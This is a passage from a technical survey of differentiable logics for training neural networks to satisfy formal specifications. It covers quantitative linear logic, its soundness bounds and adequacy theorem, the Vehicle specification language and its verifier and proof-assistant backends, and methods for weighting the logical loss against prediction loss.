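None of these proofs involves gradient descent. The formal language treats a network as an arbitrary function, has no "for all inputs" quantifier and uses exact real numbers. It includes no training data and no search for violating inputs. The shadow-lifting results also cover only conjunctions, whereas the ACAS Xu property φ₂ is a disjunction.

Even for a conjunction, a positive slope can be too small to matter. If nine comparisons each have a truth value of 0.1, the product's slope with respect to each one is 0.1⁸, or one hundred-millionth, yet product logic still passes the test because the slope is positive. The slope also describes the effect of improving one comparison while the others stay fixed. But all the comparisons depend on the same weights, so a network may be unable to improve one without harming another.

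In 2024, Affeldt and colleagues called soundness and shadow-lifting strictly desirable and concluded that Gödel, Łukasiewicz and Yager logic are probably less suitable than the rest. The experiments give this ranking little support. Product logic and DL2 have both properties and Łukasiewicz logic has neither, yet in Flinkow and colleagues' traffic-sign experiment Łukasiewicz logic did about as well as product logic and better than DL2, so a logic without either property can evidently train well on some constraints.

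The 2026 paper suggests making more use of logics with an adjustable parameter. Varnai and Dimarogonas had already proposed changing ν during learning, but their experiment did not test this. Training could begin with a conjunction that rewards progress on several parts and end with one close to the minimum. The conjunction would still lack at least one of the three properties at every step, though it could lack different ones early and late in training.

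## Quantitative linear logic

Quantitative linear logic (QLL) keeps associativity and shadow-lifting but gives up idempotence. Its "and" is log-sum-exp, a function already used in cross-entropy. Flinkow and colleagues tested QLL as a training loss. Capucci and colleagues developed its theory in *Adequate Losses*, whose first version (May 2026) was titled *Quantitative Linear Logic*.

Both teams follow a principle they call naturality. Since training adds the logical loss to a prediction loss, they want the connectives to be operations that machine learning already applies to such quantities, namely sums and log-sum-exp. A formula's loss can be any real number, with zero or less counting as true. A network's raw scores can also be any real number, which justifies this range better than the reason Flinkow and colleagues give. They say that cross-entropy has the same range, but cross-entropy,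 like DL2's loss, is never negative.

### Two conjunctions from linear logic

Linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987, treats assumptions as resources that a proof uses exactly once, so it has two connectives for "and". Suppose a pizza and a salad cost 5 euros each. The additive conjunction, "pizza ∧ salad", means a free choice of either one, so 5 euros is enough. The multiplicative conjunction, "pizza ⊗ salad", means getting both, which costs 10 euros.

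In QLL, ⊗ adds losses, as DL2 does. In the running example, the third of the scores (2.0, 1.5, 1.0) should be the largest. The two comparisons have losses of 1.0 and 0.5, so their ⊗ is 1.5. But QLL's losses can be negative, so one part satisfied by a wide margin can outweigh a violation in another. For example, −3 and 1 add up to −2, which counts as true although the second part is false. Flinkow and colleagues train with ∧ instead, because it approaches the maximum of the losses, which is positive whenever a part is violated.

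In the residuated lattices that Affeldt and colleagues use to compare logics, ∧ is the exact minimum of the truth values. QLL's main change is to make ∧ smooth.

### The connectives

For parts with losses a and b and a parameter p > 0, the additive connectives are

- A ∧ B: (1/p) ln(e^(pa) + e^(pb))
- A ∨ B: −(1/p) ln(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb))

These are the smooth maximum and minimum from the section on signal temporal logic, with p in place of k. Here "and" is the smooth maximum because a high loss means a violation. (One equation in *Adequate Losses* swaps the symbols for the two connectives.)

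The slope of A ∧ B with respect to a is e^(pa) / (e^(pa) + e^(pb)), so the part with the larger violation gets more of the gradient. For A ∨ B, the slope is e^(−pa) / (e^(−pa) + e^(−pb)), which favours the part that is closer to holding. In both cases the two slopes are positive and add up to 1. In the running example:

| p | Conjunction | Slopes for the two comparisons | Disjunction | Slopes for the two comparisons |
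|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.474 | 0.62, 0.38 | 0.026 | 0.38, 0.62 |
| 2 | 1.157 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.343 | 0.27, 0.73 |
| 5 | 1.016 | 0.92, 0.08 | 0.484 | 0.08, 0.92 |
| 10 | 1.001 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.499 | 0.01, 0.99 |
| ∞ | 1.000 | 1, 0 | 0.500 | 0, 1 |

Capucci and colleagues call p the degree of hardness. As p grows, the connectives approach the exact maximum and minimum. At p = 1, the conjunction's gradient lowers the first score with strength 0.62 and the second with strength 0.38, and raises the third with strength 1. Unlike the Varnai–Dimarogonas conjunction, this one never gets worse when one of its parts improves.

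The drawback is that repeating a part changes the result. "A and A" has the loss of A plus ln(2)/p, which is 0.69 at p = 1 and 0.14 at p = 5. Listing the first comparison of the running example twice raises the loss from 1.474 to 1.958 at p = 1, and from 1.016 to 1.147 at p = 5. The same repetition raises DL2's loss by 1.0.

The effect of p depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score changes the slopes exactly as doubling p would, so p = 5 is a much softer setting for probabilities, which differ by at most 1, than for raw scores that differ by 20. Capucci and colleagues prove a related result in their algebra, where all finite values of p give the same structure up to a rescaling and only infinite p gives a different one.

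Flinkow and colleagues stress that the slopes never reach zero, but this is true only in exact arithmetic. In single precision with p = 5, a comparison's slope rounds to 0 if its loss is more than about 21 below another's.

### Gradients after the formula holds

Because the slopes add up to 1 at any loss, a conjunction that holds by a wide margin still has a gradient, which helps the search for violating inputs. The same gradient keeps pushing a satisfied network toward wider margins during training, and nothing in the logical loss itself stops this.

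Flinkow and colleagues write that gradients should shrink as constraints become satisfied without vanishing. Their formula for classification robustness has this property, though the connectives alone do not, because the formula includes a trivial comparison of the correct label's score with itself. This comparison, which also makes the loss equal to cross-entropy at p = 1, always has a loss of 0 and no effect on the scores, but it takes a share of the gradient. As the other comparisons improve, that share approaches 1 and the gradient on the scores shrinks.

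### "Not" and "if"

Negation flips the sign of the loss, so QLL can negate any formula directly, and "not (A and B)" has the same loss as "not A or not B". The only odd case is a loss of exactly 0, where A and "not A" both count as true, as in temporal logics.

The implication A ⊸ B has the loss b − a. It holds when B is at least as true as A, so QLL also uses it to compare scores. For example, "the third score is at least the first" becomes y₃ ⊸ y₁, with a loss of 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0.

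This implication differs from the ordinary "if". Consider the rule "if the first score is at least 1.8, the third must be at least the second", with scores (3.0, 1.5, 1.6). The premise and the conclusion are both true, with losses of −1.2 and −0.1, so the rule holds. But the implication has a loss of −0.1 + 1.2 = 1.1, because the conclusion is true by a smaller margin than the premise. The formula "not A or B" expresses the ordinary meaning, and its loss here is about −0.1 for large p.

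Implication does work well for selecting the correct label. Flinkow and colleagues write a specification as a conjunction over all labels c of "if the label is c, then Q_c". The premise has a loss of 0 if c is the correct label and infinity if it isn't. For the correct label, subtracting 0 leaves the loss of Q_c unchanged. For every other label, subtracting infinity gives −∞, and since e^(−∞) = 0, that implication drops out of the conjunction.

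The direction of the scale makes formulas about the network's outputs easy to get wrong. The loss of the formula yᵢ is the raw score of label i, so yᵢ becomes truer as the score falls, although a higher score makes the label more likely. A comparison such as y₃ ⊸ y₁ is still correct. But a rule written as "not yᵢ or not yⱼ" to forbid a network from predicting two opposite faces of a die would instead require it to predict at least one of them. The printed formula for strong classification robustness has a similar error. Under the paper's definition of implication, it requires the correct label's score to be at most the threshold instead of at least. The paper's prose states the requirement correctly, so the formula is probably a misprint. Using the negated score as the loss of yᵢ would be less error-prone.

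### What a finite p does to soundness

Flinkow and colleagues prove that, when p is infinite, a formula is true if and only if its loss is at most 0. This holds for "and" because the maximum of several losses is at most 0 exactly when all of them are, and for "or" because the minimum is at most 0 exactly when at least one of them is. For implication, it holds by definition, because the paper defines the Boolean meaning of A ⊸ B by comparing the losses of A and B.

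Their training runs use p = 1, 2, 5 and 10, where the theorem does not apply. Both connectives can then have the wrong sign:

| Losses of the parts | Correct verdict | Exact value | p = 1 | p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 and −0.3, joined by "and" | True | −0.2 | 0.444 | −0.105 |
| 0.3 and 0.4, joined by "or" | False | 0.3 | −0.344 | 0.205 |

How far can the value be off? Suppose a conjunction has n parts and the largest loss is m. The sum of the exponentials is at least its largest term, e^(pm), and at most n copies of it:

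e^(pm) ≤ e^(pa₁) + … + e^(paₙ) ≤ n e^(pm).

Taking logarithms and dividing by p gives

m ≤ loss of the conjunction ≤ m + ln(n)/p.

Flipping the signs gives the matching result for a disjunction, whose loss is at most the smallest loss and at least that minus ln(n)/p. Some values therefore settle whether the formula is true even at finite p:

| Connective | Certainly true if the loss is | Certainly false if the loss is |
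|---|---|---|
| "And" with n parts | at most 0 | above ln(n)/p |
| "Or" with n parts | at most −ln(n)/p | above 0 |

For nested formulas, the loss can be either too low or too high. The dice constraint, which requires exactly one of each pair of opposite faces, is a conjunction of six two-part disjunctions. At p = 5, its loss can be up to ln(2)/5 ≈ 0.14 too low or ln(6)/5 ≈ 0.36 too high. A loss of −0.14 or below therefore shows that the constraint holds, but a loss of −0.1 does not.

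Classification robustness needs a threshold above 0. The extra comparison adds e^0 = 1 to the sum, so the loss is above 0 for every finite p, and counting only losses of at most 0 as true would reject every network. If another label's score matches or exceeds the correct label's, the sum is at least 2, so a loss below ln(2)/p proves that the correct label has the highest score. At p = 1, this is the fact that a label with more than half the probability must be the most likely.

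A larger p makes the value more accurate but concentrates the gradient on the largest loss. With ten parts, keeping the error below 0.1 requires a p of about 23. A comparison whose loss is 0.5 below the largest then gets roughly 1/100,000 of the largest one's gradient, which is hardly better than with the exact maximum.

As with any unsound loss, these errors can affect training and attacks but not the verified results, because the verifier checks the original comparisons.

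### Proofs with a degree of validity

The smooth "and" also violates the standard proof rule in linear logic that if A and B each follow from the same assumptions, so does A ∧ B. Since A follows from itself, the rule implies that A ∧ A follows from A. But if A has a loss of 0.4, A ∧ A has a loss of 1.09 at p = 1, so it is less true than the assumption.

Capucci and colleagues keep the rule and give each proof a degree of validity between 0 and infinity. The proof of "A ∧ A" from A has validity 2^(−1/p), which is 0.5 at p = 1 and 0.87 at p = 5. The provability of a statement is the highest validity among its proofs. A loss ℓ corresponds to the degree e^(−ℓ), so a lower loss means a higher degree. A loss of 0 corresponds to a degree of 1, positive losses to degrees between 0 and 1, and negative losses to degrees above 1.

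The running example at p = 1 shows how a proof gets its degree:

1. The network's scores supply the axioms. The formula y₁ has the degree e^(−2.0), y₂ has e^(−1.5), and "not y₃" has e^(1.0).
2. Each comparison combines "not y₃" with another score, and their degrees multiply. This gives e^(−1.0) = 0.368 for the first comparison and e^(−0.5) = 0.607 for the second.
3. The rule for ∧ adds the reciprocals of the two degrees and takes the reciprocal of the sum, which gives 1 / (2.718 + 1.649) = 0.229.

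The loss from the table was 1.474, and e^(−1.474) is also 0.229. By the adequacy theorem (Theorem 6.4 in *Adequate Losses*), e^(−loss) equals the provability of the specification from the network's scores and the label, for any network, data point, input and p.

Part of this holds by design. The paper defines a network's degree of satisfaction as e^(−loss), so a lower loss means better satisfaction by definition, and its proof rules are designed to match the arithmetic of the connectives. The theorem adds that no proof can reach a higher degree than the direct calculation, because no rule can produce a conclusion with a higher degree than its numerical value allows. An induction on the formula then shows that some proof reaches that value.

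They also prove cut elimination, which says that removing the intermediate lemmas from a proof never lowers its validity, so a statement's provability can be found by checking only finitely many proofs. Bailitis and colleagues report that they have since formalised the calculus, including this argument, in the proof assistant Rocq.

If a proof in the calculus leads from A to B with validity r, the loss of B is at most the loss of A minus ln(r). When r is 1, B never has a larger loss than A, which is the monotonicity that Li and colleagues found missing in DL2. When r is below 1, as for "A ∧ A", the loss can rise by at most −ln(r). A team could use such proofs to find how much rewording a specification might change its loss.

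### What adequacy says about truth

A specification's degree of provability can rise even when the specification goes from true to false in the ordinary sense. If two comparisons each hold by a margin of 0.1, their conjunction has a loss of 0.593 and a provability of 0.55 at p = 1. If training then changes the comparisons' losses to 0.3 and −2, the first comparison is violated and the conjunction becomes false, but the conjunction's loss falls to 0.396 and its provability rises to 0.67. At p = 5, the same change correctly raises the conjunction's loss, from 0.039 to 0.300.

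Capucci and colleagues also derive a yes-or-no version of the theorem, in which a network satisfies a specification exactly when its provability is above 0. This threshold suits the calculus because a statement has provability above 0 in QLL exactly when it is provable in a standard version of linear logic. But it is far too lenient for checking a network, because e^(−loss) is above 0 for every finite loss. The running example would pass with a provability of 0.229, even though the network violates it.

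The useful threshold is 1, which corresponds to a loss of 0, but it gives the right answer for both "and" and "or" only when p is infinite. The paper suggests using a finite p for training and an infinite one for testing. This takes almost no extra work, since it only replaces log-sum-exp with the exact maximum and minimum. The test then gives an exact verdict at one input.

### The gaps that remain

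The adequacy theorem covers "for all ten labels", which is a finite conjunction, but it applies at only one input at a time. If the PGD search misses a violation, the loss is computed at a different input, where its logical interpretation is correct but does not reveal the violation.

Flinkow and colleagues say QLL's biggest limitation is that they cannot explain its experimental behaviour. In particular, they have no rigorous bound linking the logical loss after training to the truth of the specification. The ln(n)/p bound already provides such a link at a single input, for formulas that combine comparisons using "and" and "or". A bound for the whole region would be much more useful because it could replace some of the computationally intensive verification.

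Capucci and colleagues plan to add quantifiers to the logic, including soft ones that integrate over a probability distribution instead of taking the worst case. They point out that the training objective already mixes the two kinds, since it takes the maximum over the input region and an average over the data. Soft quantifiers would be smooth, but they could give rare violations too little weight. Suppose a property has a loss of −1 everywhere except in a millionth of the region, where its loss is 5. If the quantifier averages e^(loss) over the region and takes the logarithm, the result is about −0.9996, even though the specification is false. The corresponding formula for p = 5 gives about 2.2, so the choice of p would matter even more than it does for "and".

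Some questions are open even without quantifiers. The adequacy proof needs an extra rule, MIX*, to handle labels with probability 0, and the authors call the rule's logical status their most pressing puzzle. The calculus also cannot prove every law that holds for real numbers. For instance, adding a loss to a conjunction gives the same result as adding it to each part, but the calculus can prove this only once the formulas have specific numerical values. This limits what one can prove about a specification before there is a network to evaluate it on, but it does not undermine the adequacy theorem, which always starts from a network's actual scores.

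## Languages that compile one specification to losses, verifiers and proofs

A verifier can compensate for an unsound loss only if it checks the same property that the team trained for. This is hard to ensure when the team writes separate versions of the property for training, verification and proof. For example, Vehicle's tutorial on training translates "f(0) > 2" by hand into the loss f(0) − 2, with positive values meaning false. The loss should be 2 − f(0), because minimising f(0) − 2 pushes f(0) below 2, the opposite of what the property requires.

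A compiler can avoid mismatches between the training, verification and proof versions of a specification by generating them all from one text. The compiler for Vehicle, a specification language that Daggitt and colleagues described in 2025, generates a loss function, queries for the verifier Marabou and code for proof assistants.

### A specification, line by line

The car controller from the discussion of soundness is Vehicle's standard example. The car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide while a crosswind pushes it sideways. At each time step, the network turns the last two sensor readings into a change in sideways velocity. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed shifts by at most 1 metre per second at each step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres. With short names, the specification for the network looks like this:

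```
type Readings = Tensor Real [2]
now    = 0
before = 1

@network
controller : Readings -> Tensor Real [1]

rescale : Readings -> Readings
rescale r = foreach i . (r ! i + 4) / 8

nearCentre : Readings -> Bool
nearCentre r = forall i . -3.25 <= r ! i <= 3.25

steersBack : Readings -> Bool
steersBack r =
  -1.25 < controller (rescale r) ! 0 + 2 * (r ! now) - (r ! before) < 1.25

@property
safe : Bool
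safe = forall r . nearCentre r => steersBack r
```

The first line defines the input type, a tensor (an array) of two real numbers, and the next two lines name its positions. The compiler tracks the size of every tensor, so it rejects a specification that refers to a third reading.

The `@network` declaration gives the controller's type but not its weights. Users supply the trained network as a file when they run the compiler, so the same specification works for many candidate networks. Similar declarations, `@parameter` and `@dataset`, bring in values such as ε or a set of images.

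`rescale` converts the readings from metres to the network's scale of 0 to 1. `foreach` builds a tensor one entry at a time, and `!` picks out an entry. The precondition, `nearCentre`, is shorthand for two pairs of bounds, because its `forall` covers only two positions. `steersBack` is the postcondition. The `forall` in the last line covers infinitely many pairs of readings, and `=>` means "if … then".

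The version that Daggitt and colleagues printed in 2025 uses a name it never defines and gives the postcondition an input with one entry instead of two. A type-checker catches both kinds of error but can miss others. For example, Vehicle's introductory tutorial labels the ACAS Xu distances as metres and the speeds as metres per second, although the numbers are in feet. The compiler treats distances and speeds as plain real numbers, so it accepts the specification with either label.

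### The embedding gap

The specification constrains readings in metres, but a verifier works with the network's rescaled inputs. A complete safety proof therefore has three parts:

1. Any controller that satisfies the property in metres keeps the car on the road.
2. Any network that satisfies a matching property on rescaled inputs also satisfies the property in metres once the rescaling is added.
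3. The trained network satisfies the property on rescaled inputs.

Proof assistants work well for the first part and verifiers for the third. Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical method for the second part the embedding gap. Verifiers can't reason about arbitrary code around a network. Proof assistants could in principle, but someone would have to write the rescaled property by hand, which for an image classifier may involve tens of thousands of inputs with no physical meaning.

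Vehicle derives the rescaled property by algebra. Let x₀ and x₁ be the network's inputs and y its output. Since x₀ = (current + 4)/8, the current reading is 8x₀ − 4, and the previous one is 8x₁ − 4. Substituting these into the precondition gives bounds of 0.09375 and 0.90625 on both inputs. In the postcondition, "output + 2 × current − previous" becomes y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4. This expression violates the property if it is at least 1.25 or at most −1.25, and the compiler makes a separate query for each case:

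| Query | Bounds on x₀ and x₁ | Violation to search for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09375 to 0.90625 | y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≥ 5.25 |
| 2 | 0.09375 to 0.90625 | y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≤ 2.75 |

The property holds exactly when neither query has a solution. Suppose the network returns 0 at x₀ = 0.75 and x₁ = 0.625. The expression then equals 12 − 5 = 7, which solves the first query. Vehicle converts the solution back into physical units, so the engineer sees a counterexample with readings of 2 metres and 1 metre. In larger specifications, the compiler removes the physical variables using Gaussian elimination for equations and Fourier–Motzkin elimination for inequalities.

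Rounding can put a converted counterexample just outside the region the property covers. In the ACAS Xu tutorial, Vehicle reports one with an intruder heading of 3.099997, but the precondition requires at least 3.10, so that input doesn't violate the property. A real violation probably exists nearby, but confirming it would require running the network on an input inside the region.

*The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) addresses the gap by leaving the property in physical units and adding the rescaling to the network as extra operations. The verifier then checks the enlarged network. This also lets a specification feed one network's output into another, but it makes verification harder. On ten ACAS Xu properties, the verifier PyRAT reached an answer for six with the usual rescaled specifications but only two with the rescaling built into the network. Another verifier,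 nnenum, went from ten answers to seven because it crashed on the other three. The Python version of Marabou reported counterexamples to three properties that should have none.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) called Vehicle the only existing attempt to close the embedding gap with a programming language. Daggitt and colleagues also wrote that CAISAR does not solve the problem. Alberti and colleagues' results show that CAISAR now solves it for verification, though with some loss of speed and reliability.

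### The loss backend

For training, the compiler splits the specification into a search region and a loss. The bounds on the readings define the region, and a differentiable logic translates the postcondition. If s stands for "output + 2 × current − previous", the DL2 loss at one pair of readings is

max(−1.25 − s, 0) + max(s − 1.25, 0),

apart from the constant that DL2 adds at exact ties. A controller that always returns 0 has s = 3 at readings of 2 and 1, so its loss there is 1.75. The worst readings are 3.25 and −3.25, where s = 9.75 and the loss is 8.5. A good search would find that corner, and training would then lower the controller's output there.

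Flinkow and colleagues noted in their 2025 framework paper that Vehicle's training algorithm was not yet final. An earlier version of Vehicle's training page contained only a warning that the Python interface was undocumented. The current version, *Training with a specification*, documents interfaces for PyTorch and TensorFlow. A user loads the specification and gets a Python function for each property. The function takes a network and returns a logical loss, which the user adds to the prediction loss.

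A "for all" over inputs becomes a search for a high loss, and an "exists" becomes a search for a low one. The default search is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves each input by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. It uses ten samples and five steps, with the step size set from the bounds. Flinkow and colleagues used 80 restarts and 50 steps for the gliding drone, so difficult properties may need a stronger search than the default. Users can supply their own search method for each quantified variable.

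The page lists two built-in logics, DL2 and one named Vehicle. The 2025 paper also listed Gödel, product, Łukasiewicz and Yager logic. The page is inconsistent about which logic is the default, so choosing one explicitly is safest.

Users can also define a logic as a record with 13 entries. Two give the values for true and false, six translate comparisons, and three translate "not", "and" and "or". The last two combine a whole tensor of losses into one number, for example when nine comparisons must all hold. Vehicle's *Differentiable Logics* includes a sample record modelled on DL2:

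| Formula | Loss in the sample record |
|---|---|
| true | 0 |
| false | 1,000,000, because Vehicle does not yet support infinite values |
| x ≤ y | max(x − y, 0) |
| A and B | a + b |
| A or B | a × b |
| not A | 1/a |
| x = y | −\|x − y\| |
| x ≠ y | \|x − y\| |

The last three rows are faulty. The false statement "3 = 5" has a loss of −2, while the true statement "3 ≠ 5" has a loss of 2, so training would push apart numbers that should be equal and pull together numbers that should differ. Negation fails too. If A is false by 2, "not A" is true but has a loss of 0.5, and if A is true, the formula divides by zero. The record's type only fixes what kind of value each operation takes and returns, so it doesn't rule out these errors. Anyone who defines a logic has to check its soundness separately.

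### What each backend rejects

A specification that works for training may be impossible to verify or export, because the three backends accept different formulas.

| Backend | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | In principle, any specification that passes the type-checker | Specifications with type errors |
| Marabou queries | Linear comparisons, and quantifiers of one kind | Products of unknowns, such as a reading times the network's output; alternating quantifiers, such as "for every x there is a y" |
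| Proof assistants | Most specifications, including non-linear ones | A "for all" over network inputs inside the condition of an "if" |

The restrictions on queries come from Marabou, and Vehicle does not extend what Marabou can verify. Some specifications run to more than 300 lines, where a single non-linear expression would be hard to find from a bare error message. The compiler therefore runs its type-checker again, with special rules that track where non-linear terms and alternating quantifiers arise, to explain the error.

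The restriction for proof assistants has a different cause. In a language like Agda, the condition of an "if" must be something the program can compute. Agda cannot compute whether a claim holds for every input of a network whose weights it does not have. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) describes how the compiler determines which formulas are computations and which are statements to prove. If a specification uses the same function in both ways, the compiler produces two copies.

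### The exported proof and what it assumes

Once Marabou has shown that neither query has a solution, Vehicle can export the result. Vehicle's *Exporting to Agda* shows the output for the car. The generated file declares the controller as a postulate, a function that Agda assumes to exist without a definition, and states `safe` as a lemma about it. Instead of an ordinary proof, the lemma uses a call to Vehicle, which looks up the stored verification result.

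The stored result includes a hash of the network file. If someone retrains the network, the hash no longer matches and Agda rejects the lemma. Otherwise the check is quick because it does not run Marabou again, which matters because people often recheck an Agda file several times a minute while working on it.

The lemma provides exactly what the proof about the car needs. Without any steering or change in the wind, the car would move sideways by the same amount as in the last step. Its next position is therefore

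2 × current position − previous position + controller output + wind shift.

By the lemma, the output equals −2 × current reading + previous reading, plus a remainder smaller than 1.25. With a perfect sensor, the positions would cancel, leaving only the remainder and the wind shift. Sensor errors add at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The car therefore ends up less than 1.25 + 1 + 0.75 = 3 metres from the centre, which is half the width of the road. The next reading is within 3.25 metres, so the lemma applies again. By induction, the car stays on the road forever, whereas automated tools for neural control loops usually cover only a limited number of steps.

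The theorem still depends on several things that Agda does not check:

- The Vehicle compiler has to give the specification the same meaning in the Marabou queries and in Agda.
- Marabou's answer has to be correct despite rounding errors.
- The car has to run the verified network with the same rescaling, and its rounded arithmetic must not differ enough from real arithmetic to break the property.
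- The model of the wind, the sensor and the car's motion has to match reality.

Daggitt and colleagues are exploring proof certificates, which are records of a verifier's reasoning that a proof assistant could check. Users would then not have to trust Marabou, but they would still need a correct model of the car.

The 2026 version of Vehicle also exports to the proof assistants Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and Daggitt and colleagues proved the car's safety in each. The check on stored results works only in Agda and Rocq. Isabelle/HOL and Imandra assume the network's property, so they would still accept the proof after somebody replaced the network. Each export needed fewer than 1,000 lines of compiler code, compared with about 64,000 for training and verification.

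They also used Rocq to prove the safety of a medical device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. A neural network sets the dose based on the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Unlike the car model, this one changes continuously over time, so the proof needs Rocq's libraries for derivatives and limits. They believe this is the first proof in a general-purpose proof assistant that a continuous system with a neural controller stays safe indefinitely.

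### Other languages and libraries

VNN-LIB, the query format of the annual verifier competition, connects specification tools to verifiers. Version 1.0 had no official grammar, so verifiers adopted incompatible variants. It also allowed only one network, with one input tensor and one output tensor. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the language a grammar, a type system and a formal semantics, formalised in Agda. A query can now refer to several networks, or to two copies of the same one. Monotonicity, for example, needs two copies because it compares a network's outputs at two inputs.

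Version 2.0 also requires queries to state their number type. With `float32`, the query concerns the rounded arithmetic that the network uses. With `real`, the verifier may ignore rounding, so its answer may be wrong for the running network. The semantics is incomplete in one respect, because it depends on the meaning of ONNX, the standard file format for networks, which has no formal semantics. Roy and colleagues only define what an ONNX semantics must provide. VNN-LIB also doesn't close the embedding gap. Its variables stand for values inside the network, so a person or compiler would still have to work out numbers such as 0.09375 and 5.25 for the car.

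Flinkow and colleagues also describe PYLON, a Python framework for training with logical constraints on outputs, but it does not search an input region for violations. They describe ULLER as a proposed common language whose formulas can have classical, fuzzy or probabilistic meanings. ULLER had no implementation when they wrote in 2025.

The PyTorch library property-driven-ml stores the bounds of each input region alongside the training data. Users write the postcondition as a Python function with generic operations for "≤", "and", "or", "not" and "if", so they can switch logics without changing the constraint. They have to write the property again in a verifier's format to verify the network after training.

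| Tool | Specification language | Training | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Its own typed language | PyTorch and TensorFlow | Marabou, with export to four proof assistants |
| CAISAR | WhyML, from the program-verification platform Why3 | No | Nine verifiers and solvers |
| VNN-LIB 2.0 | Its own query format | No | Any verifier that supports the format |
| PYLON | Python | Yes, without a search over input regions | No |
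| ULLER | Its own logical language | Planned | No |
| property-driven-ml | Python | PyTorch | No |

A specification language can express properties that a verifier may be unable to prove or disprove. When Alberti and colleagues compared the outputs of two networks, every verifier they tried timed out.

### Whether the loss and the query agree

Vehicle is the only tool in the table that generates both a loss and verifier queries. Daggitt and colleagues defined formal meanings for Vehicle's core language and for both outputs. In 2025 they reported Agda proofs that each translation is sound and that the loss and the queries are logically equivalent "in some general sense".

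The strength of that equivalence depends on the logic. With DL2 and a search that always found the worst input, the loss would be 0 exactly when Marabou's queries had no solution. Łukasiewicz logic is unsound, so it allows no such equivalence. In practice, Vehicle's default search may miss the worst input. The proofs are about definitions in Agda, but the compiler is written in Haskell, so a programming error could still make the two outputs disagree.

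The Agda proofs do not cover the export to proof assistants. The 2026 paper gives a theorem for the main step of that translation, but its proof is not machine-checked and assumes that the type-checker works correctly. One line of the printed code translates "if A then B" as "A or B" in conditions that the program computes. This is probably a misprint, but a machine-checked proof about the actual code would rule out such errors.

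GradSTL links program and proof more closely by using code generated by Isabelle, but only for training. Earlier, *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving* (Chevallier, Whyte and Fleuriot, 2022) proved that a loss for temporal formulas over finite sequences is sound and that its derivative is correct.

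## Balancing the logical loss against task accuracy

A compiler such as Vehicle's can generate the logical loss, but the user must still choose its weight relative to the prediction loss. As before, the total loss is the prediction loss plus λ times the logical loss. Flinkow and colleagues give each loss its own weight in their comparison of logics, but only the ratio of the weights matters, because multiplying both by the same factor just changes the size of the gradient steps.

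### One weight, several scales

Two of the scores from the running example are x = 2.0 and y = 1.0, and the constraint is x ≤ y. The table gives the loss and the length of its gradient with respect to x and y. The fuzzy column uses the relative formula, and the signed column uses x − y, as in quantitative linear logic.

| x, y | DL2 loss | Gradient | Fuzzy loss | Gradient | Signed loss | Gradient |
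|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.41 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.41 |
| 20, 10 | 10 | 1.41 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 10 | 1.41 |
| 1.0, 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | 1.41 |

DL2's gradient is 2.8 times the fuzzy logic's gradient at the small scores and 28 times at the large ones, so you can't multiply a good weight for one logic by a fixed factor to get a good weight for the other.

Now suppose the label contradicts the constraint by requiring x to be higher than y. If these are the only classes, cross-entropy has a slope of −0.27 in x and 0.27 in y, so it widens the gap between them. With λ = 0.5, DL2 adds slopes of 0.5 and −0.5, which outweigh those from cross-entropy and narrow the gap. The fuzzy loss adds only 0.11 and −0.22, so the gap still widens.

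If the network can set the gap freely, DL2 with λ = 0.25 settles at a gap of 1.1, which satisfies the label but violates the constraint. At λ = 0.5 or above, it settles at a tie, a gap of 0. A signed loss settles at a gap of −1.1 when λ = 0.75. At λ = 1 or above, the signed loss has no minimum, because the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the gap is always smaller than 1 in magnitude. Training would then make the network ever more confident in the wrong answer.

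### Setting the weight

The simplest way to choose λ is to train with several values and keep the one with the best score on held-out data. This optimises whatever score the user picks, but every value needs a full training run. Flinkow and colleagues' experiments took almost 59 hours in total, so trying ten values of λ for each logic would have taken more than three weeks. They had used such a grid search in an earlier version of the study, and concluded that the poorly chosen values had made the comparison unfair.

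In their paper on quantitative linear logic, Flinkow and colleagues instead recalculate the weight during training:

λ = 0.5 × (length of the prediction gradient) / (length of the logical gradient).

If we treat x and y as the network's weights, this gives λ = 0.13 for DL2 and 0.38 for the fuzzy loss. In both cases, the weighted logical gradient is half as long as the prediction gradient. The logic's scale therefore cancels out, and the team could use the same factor of 0.5 for every logic.

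That factor also determines which loss takes priority when the two gradients conflict. The logical gradient is half as long as the prediction gradient and can't cancel it, so a small enough step along the combined gradient always lowers the prediction loss on that batch. If the angle between the two gradients exceeds 120 degrees, the same step raises the logical loss. This is only approximate for the team's optimiser, AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight. The priority given to the prediction loss may be one reason their MNIST networks kept nearly all their accuracy. The drawback is that the rescaled logical gradient shrinks as the network fits its data, even if the constraint is still violated. When no example in a batch violates the constraint, DL2's gradient is 0 and the ratio is undefined.

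GradNorm, which Chen and colleagues published in 2018 for networks that learn several tasks at once, also looks at how fast each loss is falling. Flinkow and colleagues used it in their comparison of logics and again in *General Framework*. For losses Lᵢ with weights wᵢ, each training step does the following:

1. Compute the length nᵢ of each loss's gradient, usually for the last layer that the tasks share. The weighted length is Gᵢ = wᵢnᵢ, and Ḡ is the average of these.
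2. Divide each loss by its value at the start of training, then divide the result by the average over all the losses. This gives rᵢ, which is above 1 for a loss that is falling more slowly than average.
3. Set the target length for each loss to Tᵢ = Ḡ × rᵢ^α, where the user chooses α.
4. Update the weight: wᵢ ← wᵢ − η × nᵢ × sign(Gᵢ − Tᵢ), where η is a small step size.
5. Rescale the weights so that they add up to the number of losses, here 2.

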